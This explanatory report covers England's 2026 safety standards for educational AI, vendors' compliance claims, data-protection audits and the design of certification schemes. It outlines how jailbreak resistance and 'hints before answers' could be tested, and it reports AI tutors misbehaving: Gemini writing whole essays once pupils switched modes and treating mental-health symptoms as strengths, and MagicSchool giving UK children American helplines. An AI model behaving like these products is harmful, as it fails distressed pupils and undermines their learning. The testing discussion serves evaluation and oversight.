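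| Security, privacy, intellectual property, testing, governance | Five separate sets of expectations | Nearly the same |
| Cognitive development | Nothing | Give hints before answers, and record when pupils ask the AI to do their thinking |
| Emotional and social development | Nothing | No human persona, and time limits that pupils can't bypass |
| Mental health | Nothing | Detect distress and direct the pupil to human help |
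| Manipulation | Nothing | No flattery, social pressure or deceptive design |

In 2025 the Department for Education said its expectations focused on outcomes, and it left vendors to choose their methods. But many of the 2026 additions prescribe a method. For example, a product should use "this system generates suggestions" instead of "I think", and should end the session when a pupil reaches the time limit.

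Rules like these are easier to check than an outcome, but a vendor can follow them without achieving their purpose. A chatbot that never uses the word "I" could still become the main companion of a lonely pupil. The Department for Education calls its cognitive and emotional standards a minimum, and says it may extend or modify them as more research emerges.

The standards are guidance, mainly for vendors, and the department tells schools only that they may find the standards helpful. A buyer can make them mandatory for bidders by writing them into a tender. The government did this in *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, a notice for a programme in which up to eight bidders will develop tools with schools. The tools must meet the standards and should be available to schools from 2027.

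### How to check four of the standards

Some of the standards take minutes to check, and others take months.

A demonstration is enough to test alerts to the safeguarding lead, because the school can send a trial alert and time it, but it covers only the messages that someone thought to type. The department wants high-risk alerts to arrive "within an agreed timescale", so the school and the vendor have to agree on the time limit, and one vendor may offer five minutes and another a day.

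To check that a tutor gives hints before answers, a tester needs scripted conversations. The tester could write scripts for five kinds of pupil: one who tries and gets stuck, one who types random numbers, one who claims the teacher has allowed full answers, one who repeats "just tell me", and one who switches to a different mode. Running each script on 20 homework questions gives 100 conversations, and the tester counts how often the tutor gives a full solution too soon.

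Deciding what "too soon" means is the difficult part. The standard allows a full solution after a "genuine learner attempt", and two testers could disagree about whether a wild guess is genuine. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* describes an online collection of examples that the department is working on with Oxford's education researchers. The collection should help with cases like this.

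Testing how a product behaves can reveal faults that a list of its features would hide. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute examined Google's Gemini app for American schools in January 2026. The app has a Guided Learning mode, which a vendor could truthfully record in a spreadsheet. But Torney reports in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that pupils could easily switch out of this mode, and that the app would then write whole essays. The English standard expects some friction or a teacher's approval before a pupil can switch to a mode that gives full solutions.

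Emotional dependence is the hardest of the four to check. A school can confirm in an afternoon that the chatbot has the required features, such as a working time limit and no human face, but it can't find out before buying whether pupils will come to depend on it. Someone would have to follow pupils for at least a term, compare them with similar pupils who don't have the chatbot, and ask whether they turn to it instead of to friends or adults. Usage records alone could be misleading, because the pupils who use the chatbot most may have been lonely to begin with. A school can't keep a tender open that long, and the vendor may change the model halfway through the study.

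### How much protection is "robust"?

Resistance to jailbreaking has to be measured with an adversarial test, in which people try hard to make the product misbehave. Both versions use the same wording, that products should "offer robust protection". The requirement doesn't specify how many attempts a product should withstand, who should make them or how often they may succeed.

Two vendors could interpret the same jailbreak-testing requirement very differently. In an example with invented figures, Vendor A takes 50 known jailbreaks from a public list, tries each one once, and blocks them all. Vendor B pays five testers to invent new attacks for two days, and they succeed in 10 of 1,000 attempts. Vendor A can advertise a perfect score, but its test was too small to support much confidence. If 6% of such attacks worked, all 50 would still fail about one time in 20. Vendor B has found that harder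 attacks succeed about 1% of the time, and it has ten faults it can now fix.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high for a school. If 300 pupils each make one attempt, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. That risk might be tolerable if a success produces a rude poem, but much less so if it produces instructions for self-harm, and the department's wording doesn't distinguish between the two.

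Vendors' published answers show how much room this leaves them. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI* describes a quiz-writing tool that only staff can use. On jailbreaking, 2Simple credits the AI provider's safeguards and the platform's own controls with "reducing the risk", and grades itself "Aligned". Teachmate considers jailbreaking unlikely because its users are teachers, and adds that it has "a range of technical measures". Neither vendor reports a test result. Both products may be adequate for teachers, but each company has in effect set its own standard and judged for itself that it met it.

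### What three organisations say they have built

The next table compares the public statements for three products. Skye is a spoken maths tutor for pupils. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* describes it as meeting all 13 standards (the company's count includes the introductory requirements about purpose and use cases). Quinly is a chatbot for pupils' wellbeing, and its maker sets out its case in *Compliance & Safety Standards*. Aila, from the public body Oak National Academy, helps teachers plan lessons. Urquhart (2026) explains how Oak thinks Aila exceeds the standards in *Choosing AI for your school?*.

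"Feature" means the organisation names something specific in the product, and "statement" means it describes a policy or gives a general assurance. All entries are the organisations' own claims.

| Standard | Skye | Quinly | Aila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Feature: uses only lessons approved by staff | Feature: a second safety check on every reply | Feature: blocks some topics, including self-harm |
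| Alerts to the safeguarding lead | Feature: flags on five levels, backed by the company's staff | Feature, in part: totals for the school, with no alert about an individual | Does not apply to teachers' products |
| Jailbreaking | Statement: "jailbreak-proof by architectural design" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hints before answers | Feature: prompts an attempt, then gives a hint | Not mentioned | Does not apply |
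| Emotional dependence | Feature: robot avatar, and sessions that schools timetable | Feature: suggests a break after 15 minutes | Does not apply, though Oak says the tone is neutral |
| Mental health | Feature: flags spoken signs of distress | Feature: recognises 30 kinds of crisis and names UK helplines | Does not apply |
| Manipulation | Statement: no flattery, pressure or advertising | Feature: opens by telling pupils it is not a real person | Statement: no flattery |
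| Governance | Statement: named safeguarding officers and published policies | Not among the standards it lists | Statement: an email address for safety concerns |

Vendors tend to name a feature where the standard describes something a buyer could identify, such as a filter or an alert, but they mostly offer assurances on jailbreaking and governance, where the wording is looser. Urquhart's article is advice for schools, not a full compliance report, so Oak may have done more than the article mentions.

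Some of Quinly's features differ from what the department asked for. The standards call for a time limit that pupils can't bypass, but Quinly only suggests a break, because a forced ending might cut a child off while they are disclosing something. Quinly also declines to report on individual pupils, arguing that they confide in it because it is anonymous. A safeguarding lead could therefore learn that some pupils were in crisis without learning which ones. A spreadsheet with one row per risk doesn't show this conflict between privacy and monitoring. Quinly deserves some credit for explaining its choice openly, but it still calls itself "aligned" with the monitoring standard, and it says there are six standards when the department's list is considerably longer.

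Quinly also reports no inappropriate responses in 3,289 conversations at six schools. A school probably couldn't confirm this, since the company keeps no transcripts.

Third Space Learning argues that Skye's design should prevent whole categories of risk, because Skye has no access to the open internet and can't produce free-form content. This is stronger protection than a filter on a general chatbot, because there is less to filter. The company's claims vary, though. Its guide for schools under the same title calls Skye "resistant" to jailbreaking, which is more modest than "jailbreak-proof", and concedes that no technology is free of risk. Skye still has to interpret and answer what children say aloud, so a tester could try to jailbreak it. When one pupil asked about its favourite film, Skye went back to the maths.

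The guide also shows why it's worth reading the evidence behind each row. Under the standards, vendors should support their claims with robust evidence. For Skye's benefits, the company cites research on tuition in general, which shows that one-to-one tuition adds up to five months' progress. Independent research on Skye itself found that pupils went from 34% correct to 92% within a session, though the company notes that this doesn't measure long-term attainment.

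### Did the standards add any features?

None of these statements names a feature added after January 2026, and neither do those from 2Simple and Teachmate. Quinly says it designed its product for safety "well before these standards were published", and Third Space Learning presents Skye's protections as part of the product's original design.

The speed of some replies supports the same conclusion. Two weeks after the first list appeared, Teachmate (2025) announced that it met all the expectations for teachers' products. It published its table for the second list after nine days. It had more warning than most because it had helped to develop the standards, but a company that can comply in nine days probably had the features already or sells a product to which the new rules barely apply. Teachmate marked three of the four additions as not applying because pupils don't use its platform.

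2Simple marked the same three rows both "Aligned" and "Not applicable". "Not applicable" is accurate, since keeping pupils away from the AI removes most of the risk. But "Aligned" could mislead a school that compares products by counting aligned rows, because a quiz generator for teachers would get the same score for emotional dependence as a pupil-facing tutor that somebody had studied for a year.

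The set-up step that confirms the safeguarding lead's contact details would be the clearest sign of the department's influence, but none of the three statements in the table mentions it. Third Space Learning offers a longer document for download that may describe the step, and other products may include it.

So far, the clearest result of the 2026 standards is a set of compliance tables. The standards may also have affected product design in ways that outsiders can't see, since vendors rarely announce that a rule made them fix something. Companies may, for example, have dropped plans for a friendly cartoon companion without telling anyone. The tutoring programme should provide better evidence, because its tools have to meet the standards as a condition of purchase and a researcher could compare them with the same companies' other products.

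### Questionnaires in the United States and Australia

American universities share a vendor questionnaire called HECVAT, which university leaders developed with EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* lists the questionnaire's subjects as cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance. A vendor can fill in the questionnaire once and give the same answers to many universities.

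The fourth version of HECVAT came out in February 2025 with new AI questions that university volunteers helped develop, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). It also added a privacy section, which members had requested to simplify their dealings with vendors (EDUCAUSE Review, *Coming in January*, 2024). The AI section, whose subject SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4* (2025) calls "AI governance", applies only to products that use AI. It contains 32 of the 321 questions, according to one count on the reference site stateofai.pages.dev.

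The University of Massachusetts requires every supplier of an AI product to complete HECVAT, which the university says it uses to assess how these products handle data. This is sensible, but it mostly covers the first two groups of safety properties, security and the vendor's own processes. A university could receive 321 good answers and still not know whether a chatbot flatters its students or writes their essays.

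American school districts often rely on data privacy agreements, many based on templates that districts share. These agreements typically limit what a vendor may do with pupils' records and require it to report breaches and delete the data when the agreement ends. Such an agreement would give a district grounds to act if a vendor sold pupils' work to advertisers, but it would help much less with a chatbot that writes pupils' essays for them.

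Australia and New Zealand share an assessment called Safer Technologies 4 Schools, so vendors don't have to answer each education authority separately. It too focuses on security and privacy. Each of the three arrangements unites many buyers behind one set of requirements, but those requirements mostly concern accounts and data. England's national standards are unusual in listing so many behavioural properties, but they come with much less provision for checking vendors' answers, and a proposed certification scheme is not yet in place.

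### The Information Commissioner's audits

The best evidence about school products concerns data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited 28 education technology firms during 2024 and 2025 and published the results in *Edtech examined* (June 2026). The firms' products ranged from classroom apps to systems for storing pupil records.

A firm that handles data only on a school's instructions is legally a "processor". If it decides to use the data for something else, such as developing a new product, it becomes a "controller" and takes on further duties. *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, which Leiu wrote for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that most of the firms thought they were only processors.

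| Problem | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Acted as controllers for some uses of pupils' data, often without realising it | Almost 70% |
| Had contracts with schools that lacked detail or required terms | About 70% |
| Kept incomplete records of how they used data | Almost 90% |
| Gave too little privacy information | About 80% |
| Kept data too long, or did not say clearly how long they would keep it | About 70% |
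| Had never carried out a data protection impact assessment | Over 40% |
| Failed to document breaches properly, or followed the wrong procedure | Over 70% |
| Could not show how children's privacy had influenced product decisions | Nearly 80% |

Each of the 28 firms counts for more than three percentage points, so small differences between these figures mean little. The results are still poor overall, and the problems went beyond paperwork. Several firms had used children's data to train AI features. One had sold supposedly anonymous pupil profiles to education researchers, and another's "anonymised" records could still identify a real person.

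The row on contracts is a good example of checkbox safety. Almost all the firms had a written contract with their schools, but about 70% of the firms had agreements that lacked something important. A spreadsheet with the question "Is there a data agreement?" would still have shown a yes for nearly every firm.

Information security, by contrast, was generally strong. This fits the prediction that vendors put their effort into what buyers can recognise. Third Space Learning and Teachmate, for instance, both mention holding Cyber Essentials, a UK security certificate, in their compliance statements. Another explanation is that firms have reason to invest in security whatever schools ask for, because a break-in embarrasses the vendor as well as harming pupils, whereas the vendor's own misuse of data may never come to light.

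Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* notes that firms joined the audits voluntarily, so those with more to hide may have stayed away. The regulator received no evidence of harm to children. It also excluded generative AI assistants from the audits, so the findings can't show how well England's standards for such products work. The audits covered few firms, but by those firms' own estimates, the suppliers of pupil record systems served more than 85% of UK schools, and the suppliers of safeguarding and data-transfer systems served more than 90%.

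The audits probably changed more than a questionnaire would have. The regulator made 596 recommendations, and the firms accepted 98% of them. The regulator has since asked the 12 firms with the highest risks for evidence that they have made the changes. Many of the promised improvements are documents, such as fuller privacy information, but a school that learns from them that its pupils' data is being used to train an AI feature can object.

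Schools can't use the audit results to choose a product, because the regulator did not name the firms. Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me complained in Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* that schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had broken the law. The suppliers' association replied that the audits had also found substantial good practice. The regulator did record 118 examples, but schools can't tell which firms those came from either.

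### Documents that match no working control

A smaller set of audits came closer to testing whether products match their documents. In written evidence to Parliament's Education Committee, the EDDS Institute described checks of ten widely used school platforms between September and December 2025. Its auditors read each vendor's documents, then inspected the system and had people walk them through it to check the vendor's claims.

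They typically found policies but no working controls that anyone could verify. In several cases, vendors could not produce a completed data protection impact assessment, evidence of security testing or a documented safeguarding control. Rules for AI features were often undeveloped or missing. The institute also found technically sound systems whose makers had poor governance. A school that read only the documents could therefore have chosen a weak product with polished policies over a better one with poor paperwork.

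This evidence should carry less weight than the regulator's. The submission omits the vendors' names and how many of the ten platforms had each fault, and it comes from an institute that carries out audits and recommends that governments require more of them. But the institute checks claims against what the system does, and vendors' compliance statements lack that check.

Behaviour has had even less outside testing. Besides the homework problem, Common Sense's reviewers found that Gemini's school app missed signs of psychosis and mania in tests covering 13 mental health topics, and sometimes presented symptoms as strengths. They rated the app "High Risk". It also treated an 11-year-old much like a school leaver, whereas the English standards ask for filtering that varies with age.

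In August 2026, Google nevertheless turned on a Gemini tab by default for many American pupils whose schools had already allowed the app or a related one. Some administrators found out only afterwards. Google may have improved the model since the January tests, but those schools weren't making a new purchase, so they had no procurement process in which to ask.

### The wrong helpline

MagicSchool AI shows that a product can have the right control and still fail a child. *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), from Digital Futures for Children, a research centre at the London School of Economics, reports on five AI tools used in British education. The centre's researchers tried the tools between December 2024 and February 2025, and again in August 2025.

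Researchers who tested MagicSchool's chatbot found that it could give American helpline numbers to children in the UK who reported bullying or suicidal thoughts. In their tests, it also would not engage with a child seeking help until the child had mentioned suicide several times. Although the company advertised the product's safety and privacy, the product allowed tracking cookies by default for users as young as 12, including cookies from advertisers on adult websites.

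The centre is a joint venture with 5Rights, which campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology, and it published the findings just before a parliamentary debate on such rules. The findings still show that the chatbot gave an American phone number, which would not help a child in Leeds, but they don't show how often it did so. The centre also did not follow a particular school's purchase, so the findings don't show what any buyer had asked MagicSchool.

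By the time of the August tests, the department's list for England had already included two relevant requests for seven months. It asked that products point pupils to "appropriate guidance and support resources" after an attempt to reach prohibited content, and that they alert supervisors to possible safeguarding disclosures. A vendor could have truthfully answered the first request with "Yes, the chatbot provides helpline numbers", but nobody could judge from that answer alone whether the support was appropriate.

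The 2026 standards are better on this point. They call for a published crisis protocol and for replies that always direct the pupil to human help, such as a teacher, a parent or a crisis service, but they don't require that the pupil can ring the crisis service. A school could find a number that fails this test with a single scripted conversation from a British pupil's account, as long as the tester reads the number and doesn't just check that the reply includes one.

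## How are independent certification schemes for AI designed?

In a certification scheme, one organisation examines an AI product or its maker, and many buyers rely on the result. A school, for example, can check a helpline number itself, but it doesn't have the resources to test everything a chatbot might say to a pupil, and a hundred schools that tried would mostly repeat each other's work. Schemes differ in what the examiner looks at, who pays for the examination and how long the result stays valid.

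### Who does what

The UK's scheme for digital identity services, such as apps that let people prove their age, shows the usual division of work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Certification scheme for the UK digital identity and attributes trust framework* sets out most of the roles:

- The scheme owner makes the rules and decides what they mean. Here the owner is the department, and officials in one of its offices manage the scheme from day to day.
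- The standard is the list of requirements, which this scheme calls a trust framework.
- Conformity assessment bodies examine services against the standard and certify those that pass. Each body needs the department's approval.
- The accreditation body, the UK Accreditation Service, confirms that these assessors are competent and impartial. It does not examine the services.
- The certificate holder is the company whose service has passed.

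A certification body may certify services while it is still being accredited. This lets a new scheme open sooner, but early buyers have to trust assessors whose competence nobody has yet confirmed.

Suppose the vendor of the homework chatbot wants a certificate under a scheme like this. It chooses an approved assessor, pays a fee and agrees on the scope, which states the product and use the certificate will cover. The assessor examines the product and lists its failures, and the vendor fixes them. Somebody who took no part in the examination then decides whether to issue the certificate, as the international rules for such assessors require. Schools should read the scope, because a certificate for the vendor's lesson planner would be no evidence about its chatbot for pupils.

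The next stage is surveillance, in which the assessor rechecks the product while the certificate is valid, on a schedule or after a complaint. If the product no longer meets the standard, the assessor can suspend the certificate while the vendor fixes the problem, or withdraw it. Vendors may be slow to remove an outdated badge from their websites, so buyers also need a public register of current certificates.

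People often use "accreditation" for both levels of checking. The UK Safer Internet Centre's Filtering Accreditation scheme, which the online safety charity SWGfL runs, assesses the providers of school internet filters, so it is a certification scheme in the terms above. A 2023 study for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also used "accreditation approaches" for assessments of products and of the companies that supply them. A school that sees the word "accredited" should ask whether somebody examined the product or only its certifier.

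### Certifying how a company works

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for controlling the AI it makes or uses. The company has to assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls in areas such as data, information for users and dealings with suppliers. The company states which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

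The first audit has two stages. The auditor starts by reviewing the documents to see whether the system is documented and whether the company is ready for a full audit. The auditor then interviews staff and follows samples through the records to see whether people do what the documents describe.

For example (with invented figures), the chatbot vendor's procedure might require its self-harm detector to catch at least 80% of test conversations before any release. The auditor picks three releases and finds results of 84%, 81% and 74%. Nobody approved an exception for the third, so the auditor records a nonconformity, and the vendor must find and correct the cause. A school would benefit because the auditor has caught the vendor ignoring its own tests.

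But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set the 80% threshold. A vendor that required only 50%, and documented its reason for accepting the risk, could have a perfect record of compliant releases. A good auditor might question that reason, but would normally examine the vendor's test results without writing new test conversations, so a vendor with easy tests would still have impressive records.

A school therefore cannot learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate how often the chatbot makes errors, how well it resists jailbreaking, or whether its answers are true. The certificate may not cover the chatbot at all, since a company can limit the scope to one office or product line.

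The argument for certifying a company's process is that AI products change often. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. It can remain valid when the company introduces a new model because the auditor has examined how the company handles such changes. A product test covers only the version tested. A vendor that investigates every missed alert will probably improve a weak detector over time, whereas one that passed a single test may not. The audit is useful only to the extent that the auditor understands AI well enough to recognise a poor investigation, and in 2025 ISO and the IEC published another standard on the expertise that audit teams need.

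### Certifying what a product does

Newer schemes are designed to assess the product more directly. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is the UK's national standards body and also sells assessments, launched three AI assurance schemes in October 2026. They cover high-risk biometrics (such as face recognition), the performance of large language models, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

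These subjects require very different evidence. A school that saw only BSI's name on a brochure might assume that somebody had tested the chatbot's answers, when the assessment had covered how the vendor manages risk. The performance scheme is more relevant to the school, but a model that does well on general questions can still miss a pupil who only hints at self-harm. The school would therefore have to ask which tasks the assessors used.

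Germany's TÜV organisations, best known for inspecting cars, plan to assess AI in the setting where people use it. TÜV-Verband announced in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that their joint programme will begin regular operation in 2027. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three assessments within the programme and reports that lessons from the pilots will inform the final criteria.

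Assessing a model for a particular use makes sense because the same model could be reliable when summarising police reports and dangerous when advising on medication. But this approach also makes each certificate less reusable. A vendor that sells one chatbot to primary schools, colleges and prisons might need three assessments, and would have to pass on the cost.

### Seals for education products

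Education has its own seals, which usually require less of vendors. Digital Promise, an American non-profit, launched one called Responsibly Designed AI in April 2025. It designed the seal with 39 district leaders, school technologists, other school staff and AI researchers, according to Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025). Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* requires vendors to submit evidence that they designed the product to reduce bias, that they are open about data collection and security, that the product labels AI-generated content, and that teachers keep control over how they use its output.

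Digital Promise's *Designing With, Not For* (2024) describes the pilot criteria, which included a free public privacy policy and a readable plan for responding to data breaches. A reviewer can check both by reading documents, which keeps the seal cheap and quick to award, but this will not show how the chatbot treats a distressed pupil. District staff helped choose the criteria, so other districts will probably find them relevant.

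The EDDS Institute similarly argued to Parliament that existing approaches to certifying education technology do not test whether systems operate safely in real conditions.

In a statement reproduced in Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, the Safer Internet Centre warns that accreditation under its scheme is "not a guarantee" and covers filtering but not monitoring. A school with an accredited filter therefore still has to find out whether anyone will notice a worrying message that gets past it.

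### England's proposed scheme

England may soon have a national scheme. During a parliamentary debate on a schools bill, the government had promised only to "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. In October 2026, after the Information Commissioner's audits, ministers announced a broader plan. Kenney (2026) reported in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* that it was not yet clear whether firms would have to take part.

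The Department for Education's consultation on a proposed edtech certification scheme runs from 10 November 2026 to 4 February 2027. The scheme would cover four categories of product, with some exclusions. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, lists filtering tools and management information systems, which hold pupil records, among the products covered. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) adds AI tutoring tools and platforms for pupils with special educational needs.

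Press accounts accurately describe the scheme as both government-run and independently assessed. The department would own the scheme and run it in-house, so it would set the criteria and rules. Vendors would pay accredited outside assessors to examine their products. The digital identity scheme divides the work in much the same way.

This arrangement leaves the department with its own conflict of interest, because it is also paying companies to develop AI tutoring tools and would be embarrassed if those tools failed. Having outside assessors mark the tests instead of officials would reduce the problem. But as the scheme owner, the department could still help a product by interpreting a vague requirement generously, so it should publish its interpretations for every vendor to see.

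Products would have to meet minimum safety criteria, including a requirement, quoted by Tes, that vendors design them to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a chatbot meets this requirement. One might accept a time limit and a robot avatar, while the other might want a term's worth of evidence about pupils. The department's existing standards for generative AI give assessors more detail. The University of Oxford group has also asked for edge cases for its collection of examples, and these could help assessors reach the same verdict on the same product.

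The scheme would take at least 18 months to set up. Even if work began the day the consultation closed, the first certificates could not appear before August 2028, well after the government's tutoring tools are due to reach schools. Finding assessors may take much of that time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) listed skills and access to information about AI systems among the main difficulties in the AI assessment market.

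The table compares England's plan with a company certificate and a documentary seal.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | England's proposed scheme | Responsibly Designed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the examination | How a company manages its AI | Whether a product meets minimum safety criteria | Evidence that the vendor submits about its product |
| Examiner | A certification body | An accredited assessor | Digital Promise |
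| Who pays | The company | The vendor | The vendor, at least for preparing the evidence |
| Length of certificate | Usually three years, with yearly audits | For the department to settle after the consultation | For Digital Promise to set |
| Effect of a new model | The certificate stands, and later audits can cover how the company handled the change | Earlier test results may no longer describe the product | Privacy policies may stay accurate, but evidence on bias may not |

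### Should vendors have to take part?

Under the proposal, only education technology vendors that want a certificate would have to meet the safety standards at first, although Tes reported that products "will have to meet" them. According to Lucas, ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few vendors join.

There are good practical reasons to make certification voluntary at first. If every vendor needed a certificate on the first day, a handful of new assessors would face hundreds of applications, and schools could lose useful products while vendors waited to be assessed. A voluntary period also lets the department find out which criteria assessors can't apply consistently before a badly worded criterion can force a company out of the market.

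The drawback of voluntary certification is that vendors with the weakest products are the least likely to apply. 5Rights Foundation has campaigned for clear, enforceable standards because children use these products every day, whether or not the makers have them assessed. A vendor that expects legislation to make certification compulsory may apply early to get ahead of competitors, or wait for the final rules to avoid paying for certification twice.

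Schools could make a voluntary certificate compulsory in practice by requiring it in their tenders. This would put real pressure on vendors, but it would miss free tools and features added by updates, which a legal duty on vendors could cover. Requiring a certificate would also be unwise while few products had one. If only two tutoring tools had passed, schools with this requirement would have very little choice, and the two vendors could raise their prices.

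An Illinois law signed in July 2026 instead requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The requirement applies whether or not a public body is buying anything. Certifying the homework chatbot might leave the company that trained its model largely unexamined, but the law could cover that company. It would not cover the small vendor's detector or its alerts to the safeguarding lead, so an audit of the developer can't replace an assessment of the product.

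TÜV-Verband wants independent bodies to check the safety of powerful models before release. Its members sell such checks and would gain from the rule, but the argument for it doesn't depend on who makes it. A problem in a widely used model affects every product built on it, and examining the model once could spare many vendors from looking for the same fault.

### A pass mark or a grade?

A scheme with minimum criteria produces a pass or a fail. Schools can use that result without any expertise, and a tender can easily include a pass as a requirement. But buyers can't tell from a pass whether a product is excellent or barely met the standard.

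A graded certificate rewards further improvement, as LEED does for buildings, but grades can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a chatbot scores 95 out of 100 for security, 90 for privacy and 40 for handling distress. Its average of 75 might earn a silver badge, which a parent would reasonably expect to mean that the chatbot handles distress tolerably well. The scheme could prevent this by requiring a minimum score in every subject before awarding any grade, or by publishing the separate scores beside the badge.

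With any pass mark, chance also affects which products pass. Suppose a detector must catch at least 180 of 200 test conversations (90%). A detector that would catch 88% of such conversations in the long run has about a 23% chance of passing. One that would catch 92% has about a 12% chance of failing. If the weaker detector's vendor may take the test three times, with new conversations each time, the detector's chance of passing at least once rises to about 54%.

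A larger test would reduce both errors but cost more. The scheme owner can also limit retakes or combine the results of all attempts. Vendors need a way to retake the test after a real repair, so a sensible rule might require them to explain what they changed before they try again.

### Fees that a small vendor can pay

As with FedRAMP, a fixed cost is hardest on small vendors. If certification cost £30,000 over three years (an invented figure), it would take half the revenue over that period of a vendor that charged 40 schools £500 a year, but only 0.5% for a vendor with 4,000 schools at the same price.

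Basing fees on revenue would help, although large vendors would then subsidise their competitors and might complain. The government could pay for assessments instead. That would also end the assessor's financial dependence on the company it examines, which is a weakness of the English proposal. But public money would go towards testing products that no school wants, unless vendors still paid a small fee or first showed that some schools were interested.

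A lighter examination for small companies would be a mistake, because a small vendor's chatbot can harm a pupil as much as a large vendor's. It makes more sense to vary the examination by product. For example, a quiz generator that only teachers use does not need to be tested with 200 conversations about self-harm.

Assessors can also save money by accepting existing evidence. If the vendor holds a recent security certificate, the assessor can spend the time on the chatbot's behaviour instead. This works only if the certificate covers the same product and requirements, which someone has to check.

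### When the model changes

Anthropic's retirement notice in September 2026 gave customers 61 days to move to another model. If a new assessment took 12 weeks, a chatbot built on the old model would spend more than three weeks uncertified or switched off. A scheme that demanded a full assessment after every change would also discourage vendors from making small improvements.

At the other extreme, a scheme could ignore changes until the certificate expires. A chatbot with a three-year certificate might then change models several times, and by the end the certificate would be based on tests of software that pupils no longer used.

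Most schemes need something in between, so they must decide which changes matter. FedRAMP's 2025 rules on significant changes let a vendor add a model to an approved AI service and notify agencies afterwards, as long as federal data does not reach a new service. That is reasonable for a programme concerned with data security. But even if no data moves, a new model may affect an AI tutor's behaviour more than any other change the vendor makes.

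America's medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, offers a more useful precedent. A company that makes an AI medical device can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. The plan describes each expected change, how the company will test it and what results would be acceptable. Once the regulator authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

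An assessor could agree on a similar plan with the chatbot vendor:

| Change | What happens before pupils use the new version |
|---|---|
| New model from the provider | The assessor runs a fixed set of behavioural tests, including some the vendor has never seen |
| New standing instructions for the model | The vendor repeats the relevant tests and sends the results to the assessor |
| Detector learns new slang for self-harm | The vendor runs a quick check and releases the change, and the assessor reviews it later |
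| New colours or menus | Nothing, unless they affect alerts, time limits or links to help |

The rule for new slang is looser because waiting a month for an assessor would leave pupils unprotected if they have started using a phrase the detector misses. The vendor could misuse this exception by labelling ordinary changes as urgent, so the assessor should check how often it does so.

A plan like this covers only the changes the vendor knows about. The model's provider may adjust the model or its filters without changing the version name, and the vendor may not notice. To catch such changes, the assessor could run a few dozen conversations through an ordinary pupil account every month. If the results suddenly got worse, the assessor could order a fuller test, and suspend the certificate if the vendor refused. The public register should show the date and model version of the latest test, so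 that a school considering the chatbot in November can see whether anyone has tested it since March.

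## When does a certificate show that a product is safer?

A public register can show that an assessor passed the homework chatbot in March, but the school still has to decide how much to trust the result. Certificates tend to fail in two ways. An assessor that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to be lenient, because a vendor that expects to fail can hire someone else. A badge that is easy to get also attracts the vendors who most need one, since a company with something to hide may gain much more from it than a company that schools already trust. Economists call this adverse selection. Researchers have measured both problems in factories and websites rather than AI.

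### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files a false report can lose its licence.

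Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose 233 for the new system. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
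- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

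The researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were above the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
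| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that weren't paying them, so the result can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system.

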